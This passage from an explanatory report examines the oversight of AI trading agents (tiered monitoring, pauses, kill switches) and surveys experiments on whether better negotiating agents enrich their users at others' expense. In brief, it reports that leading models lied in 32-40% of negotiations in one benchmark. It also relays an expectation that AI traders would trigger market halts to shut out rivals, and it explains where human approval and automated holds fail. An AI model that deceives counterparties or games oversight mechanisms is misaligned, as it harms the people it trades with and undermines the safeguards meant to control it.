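The 2010 crash suggests that separation could also drain liquidity in a crisis. The E-mini lost liquidity when arbitrageurs stopped bringing in buyers from other markets, and a permanent boundary would keep such buyers out from the start. Brunnermeier answers that regulators could temporarily open the boundary and let essential trading move to the venue that still works. This would help people who need to trade after the AI venue has failed. But separation would probably still make a crash inside the AI venue deeper,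 unless regulators opened the boundary fast enough for outside buyers to arrive.

Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight. Automated systems would monitor the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or systemic risk. A second set could then freeze an account or hold a transaction while gathering evidence. Human experts would review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

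The plan fits Breeden's warning that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". Brunnermeier doubts that human approval would achieve much even if regulators required it only for large trades. People who get too many requests start to approve them automatically, and people who can't understand an agent's reasoning approve blindly even when they get few requests.

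Automated holds would be fast enough, but they would have to stop the right agents. The selling program of 2010 did what its owner wanted, and the high-frequency traders in the E-mini mostly traded as usual. An overseer looking for fraud or malfunction might have let all of them continue. Freezing the high-frequency traders could even have made the fall worse by removing buyers.

A pause across the whole market avoids this problem because nobody has to identify a culprit, and the five-second pause in the E-mini is an encouraging precedent. Breeden raises the possibility of similar market-wide limits for AI trading. Brunnermeier agrees that pauses have helped, but he expects AI traders to exploit them, for instance by triggering a halt to shut out rivals. He is more sceptical of a "kill switch" that would turn off AI trading altogether. Automated traders supply most of the liquidity, so switching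 them off could cause a collapse unless a human market were ready to take over.

The 2010 pause also relied on a single exchange that could stop every E-mini trade at once. Nobody can stop thousands of separate negotiations that way. A payment company or the maker of a popular agent could block many deals, but that wouldn't bring in new buyers. Even watching the deals would be hard at present, because an overseer that monitored only the commerce protocols would miss about 80% of the agent orders in Forter's network.

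Kohli's results support acting before a crash by varying the selling rules of agents that manage savings and slowing their sales. Neither measure requires a barrier between markets or a person to approve each trade. But the simulation applied both measures to every agent at once. A firm that slowed only its own agents would sell after its rivals had pushed the price down.

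## Whether better agents make their users richer at others' expense

In experiments, people with better AI agents usually get better deals, and much of their gain comes at the other party's expense. None of these experiments ran long enough to test the more worrying claim in the inequality argument, that the advantage grows over time.

### Haggling over a list price

Tomašev and colleagues rely on a study by Zhu and colleagues for their claim that better agents get better deals. In the study, nine language models haggled over 50 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes). Every model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers set the buyer's spending limit at one of five levels, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

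To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, they took deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, played both sides. Then they replaced one side with a weaker model:

| Weaker model | Paid more as buyer | Received less as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 7% |

The buyers' losses are small partly because the list price limits them. DeepSeek-R1 gave even an equally capable buyer a discount of only about 6%, so a buyer who didn't haggle would have paid 6 or 7% more. But some buyers in the wider experiment paid more than the list price after telling the seller they had a bigger budget.

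The percentages understate the sellers' losses because they refer to price, not profit. If a shop buys something for $80 and normally sells it for $100, a 7% lower price cuts its profit from $20 to $13, or by 35%. A small shop with a cheap agent may therefore have more to lose than its customers.

One result suggests that rich people's agents will not always do better. Buyer agents with large budgets bargained less hard, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. Someone who tells an agent that price doesn't matter may therefore pay more.

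The loss estimates come from 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, so they leave out failed deals. They are also averages in dollars, so a house affects them far more than a phone does. All nine models are also old now.

### A market for colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models, real people and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. An agent then traded for each employee with a $100 budget and without human approval. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees carried out its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000.

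Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the four markets and estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price. A broken folding bike went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

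Weak buyers lost a much larger share of the price when haggling over second-hand goods than over new products. That may be because second-hand goods have no retail price that both sides know, so nothing obvious stops a good seller from asking for more.

Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance. A few dollars may not have mattered much to them. A more worrying explanation is that nobody sees the price a better agent would have got, so people with bad agents have little reason to switch.

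Users couldn't easily make up for a weak model with tougher instructions. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded cheap items with colleagues, and both models came from the same developer. Because the agents chose their own trading partners, Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling, in which case the price estimates overstate its bargaining skill.

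### When the stronger model doesn't win

A better agent can benefit its user without taking anything from anyone if it finds a deal that is worth more in total. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, could separate this kind of gain from gains at the other party's expense because they knew the total profit available in each negotiation. They ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba over supply contracts. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low.

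Better models created more value. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the companies' flagships captured 98.9% of the available profit and the weakest group 91.0%. But when a strong model met a weaker one from the same company, the strong model took more of the profit. GPT-5.2 gave up 35% of the profit when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and made $931 on average. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini gave up 52% and made $680. These mixed pairs created about as much value as equal pairs, so the difference was mostly a transfer.

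The ranking did not hold across companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the other two flagships, although it was about as good as they were at creating value. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found something similar among six models that were leading or widely used in late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, even though general benchmarks placed it close to GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents as both buyer and seller.

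Some agents bargain better than others, but users can't reliably identify them by price or reputation. This weakens the link between wealth and getting good deals, at least until someone publishes dependable rankings of bargaining skill.

Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's profit would shrink with every round of delay, and these rates mattered more than the choice of model. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 67% when the buyer's profit shrank more slowly than the seller's to about 26% when it shrank faster. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the experimental conditions together explained only 15% of the variation in the split, and the rates accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

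Anyone can write "be patient" into a prompt for free, including people with cheap agents, but the instruction may help less in a real market than in the experiment, where each agent knew the other's setting for certain. A real agent would have to convince the other side that its user can wait, and some users need the money too soon to wait.

### From a gap to a widening gap

Suppose a household puts $30,000 a year through its agents and loses 2% on every deal. It loses the same $600 every year. If it would otherwise have invested that money at 5%, it ends up about $40,000 poorer after 30 years. Even a constant disadvantage can therefore widen differences in wealth, as can any regular overcharge. "Virtual Agent Economies" makes a stronger claim, that there is a feedback loop in which the winners' gains buy them a larger advantage.

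A simple formula shows what that would take:

next year's advantage = a × (1 + skV − d)

Here a is the user's advantage this year as a fraction of V, the value the user trades in a year, so the user gains aV. The user spends a fraction s of this gain on better agents, and each dollar spent adds k to the advantage. A fraction d of the old advantage disappears as other people's agents catch up. The advantage grows only if skV is greater than d.

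A household with a 2% advantage on $30,000 of trade gains $600. If half of that advantage disappears every year, the household has to regain a full percentage point just to stay at 2%, and it has at most that $600 to spend on a better agent. A company with the same advantage on $300 million of trade has $6 million to spend on regaining the same percentage point. An agent costs roughly the same to run whether it is bargaining over a lawnmower or a warehouse, so the loop is much more plausible for large companies than for households.

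The crucial unknown is k, the extra advantage a dollar buys. Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of the same model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that larger versions got better deals. But when Liang and Xu gave GPT-5.2 more computing power for reasoning, its negotiations got shorter without any measurable change in who got what. Paying for a better model seems to help, but paying for more reasoning from the same model may not, so a user who already has the best model on sale may gain very little by spending more.

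Big companies might get around that limit. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe a loop in which a dominant company uses its private data to build better agents, which attract more customers and so bring in more data. They also point out that rich users could run many agents at once. Neither advantage depends on buying a better model off the shelf, but the bargaining experiments didn't test them.

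There is also little sign that faster bargaining, which "Virtual Agent Economies" calls "high-frequency negotiation", would add much to the loss. Some of the weaker buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, and reached the 30-round limit without a deal. GPT-5.2 gained as a seller by holding out longer than GPT-5-mini, but it held out for less than half a round more on average.

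### What speed earns in real markets

In high-frequency trading, a few firms have profited from being slightly better than everyone else. When the price of a share changes in one market, offers elsewhere are briefly out of date, and fast traders race to accept them before their owners can cancel. Ordinary market data show only who won these races, so Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts.

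Traders raced an average of 537 times a day over the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and won about £2 on average. The researchers estimate that these races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82% of the races, largely at the expense of traders outside the top six.

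This is good evidence that tiny advantages can add up to large sums if they recur often enough. But the cost to everyone else is thinly spread. Aquilina and colleagues put it at about 0.005% of the value traded, which would be $1.50 on the household's $30,000, compared with the $600 it loses to a 2% gap in bargaining skill. Nine weeks of data are also too few to show whether the six firms were pulling further ahead. The six firms also accounted for 87% of the losses in these races, and the competition forces firms to keep paying for faster equipment, such as microwave links between exchanges.

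Haggling also rewards skill differently from a race. A slightly better haggler gets a slightly better price, whereas the winner of a race takes the whole prize, so even a lead of a millionth of a second is worth paying for. AI agents competing for the last hotel room or a place in a queue would be in something closer to a race, but the market's rules could remove the reward for speed. Aquilina and colleagues discuss one way to do this in stock markets, frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then handles them together.

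### Whether cheap agents would close the gap

Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have access to basic agents, but they expect inequality to persist in the most valuable uses. Falling costs could make a "good-enough" agent widely available, though developers have a reason to keep their best planning and tools for customers who pay more.

So far, cheap models seem to be catching up faster at avoiding deals that lose money than at winning good ones. Liang and Xu counted how often at least one side agreed to a contract that would lose it money. This happened 36% of the time when two copies of GPT-4o-mini negotiated, but only 3% of the time with two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash, another model in the weakest group. The Gemini pair also captured almost as much of the available profit as the flagships did. GPT-5-mini rarely agreed to such contracts either, but it still got a smaller share of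 the profit than GPT-5.2 when the two negotiated.

Ríos and colleagues conclude that better general reasoning doesn't make models bargain alike. But they compared models on sale at the same time, so their results don't show whether the gap shrinks from one generation to the next.

What people would do without an agent also matters. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. *PieArena* (2026) reports that the best agents already negotiate at the level of people with business-school training, though it measured lie rates of 32% to 40% for Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone with a mediocre agent could pay more for a car than a neighbour with an excellent one, but still less than they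 would pay today.

Trade between unequal agents doesn't have to widen the gap between them. *Diagon* (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI agents could pay one another to do tasks. Wealth ended up more equal than when each agent did its own work, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42 (0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one party has everything). This result may not apply to haggling over a price, because the simulation was about hiring, where an agent can gain by handing a task to a better worker.

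### Equal budgets for unequal agents

A fixed price is the simplest protection against a better haggler, and most shops already sell to both people and agents that way. Where people or agents do bargain, Sharp and colleagues suggest "universal basic agency", which would entitle everybody to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. A government could provide the agent itself or subsidise private ones, though a single public provider might lock users in. A minimum standard would at least deal with the agents that sign loss-making contracts.

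The auction that Tomašev and colleagues propose is more ambitious. It follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of a fair auction. Agents would have equal budgets in a virtual currency and bid for things like computing power, access to private datasets or a priority slot for running a task, but not for the agents themselves.

The auction is fair in Dworkin's sense if it passes his "envy test", meaning that no user would rather have someone else's resources and leftover currency than their own. With equal budgets and the same prices for everyone, it should pass, because anyone who preferred another user's bundle could have bought it. People would still end up with different things, but because of their preferences rather than their budgets.

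Budgets wouldn't stay equal if people could exchange the currency for ordinary money, because rich users could buy more of it. The auction also wouldn't affect a private sale between a car dealer's agent and a customer's, which is much closer to the bargaining in which researchers have measured the gap. People without agents would have no one to bid for them, a problem the DeepMind paper acknowledges.

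They also concede that better agents might bid more cleverly or make better use of what they win. Suppose two users each start with 100 credits and need an hour of computing time before morning. One agent has worked out that demand falls after 2 a.m., so it waits and pays 20 credits. The other pays 60 at 8 p.m. The second user would rather have the first user's hour and 80 leftover credits, and could have had them if the second agent had also waited.
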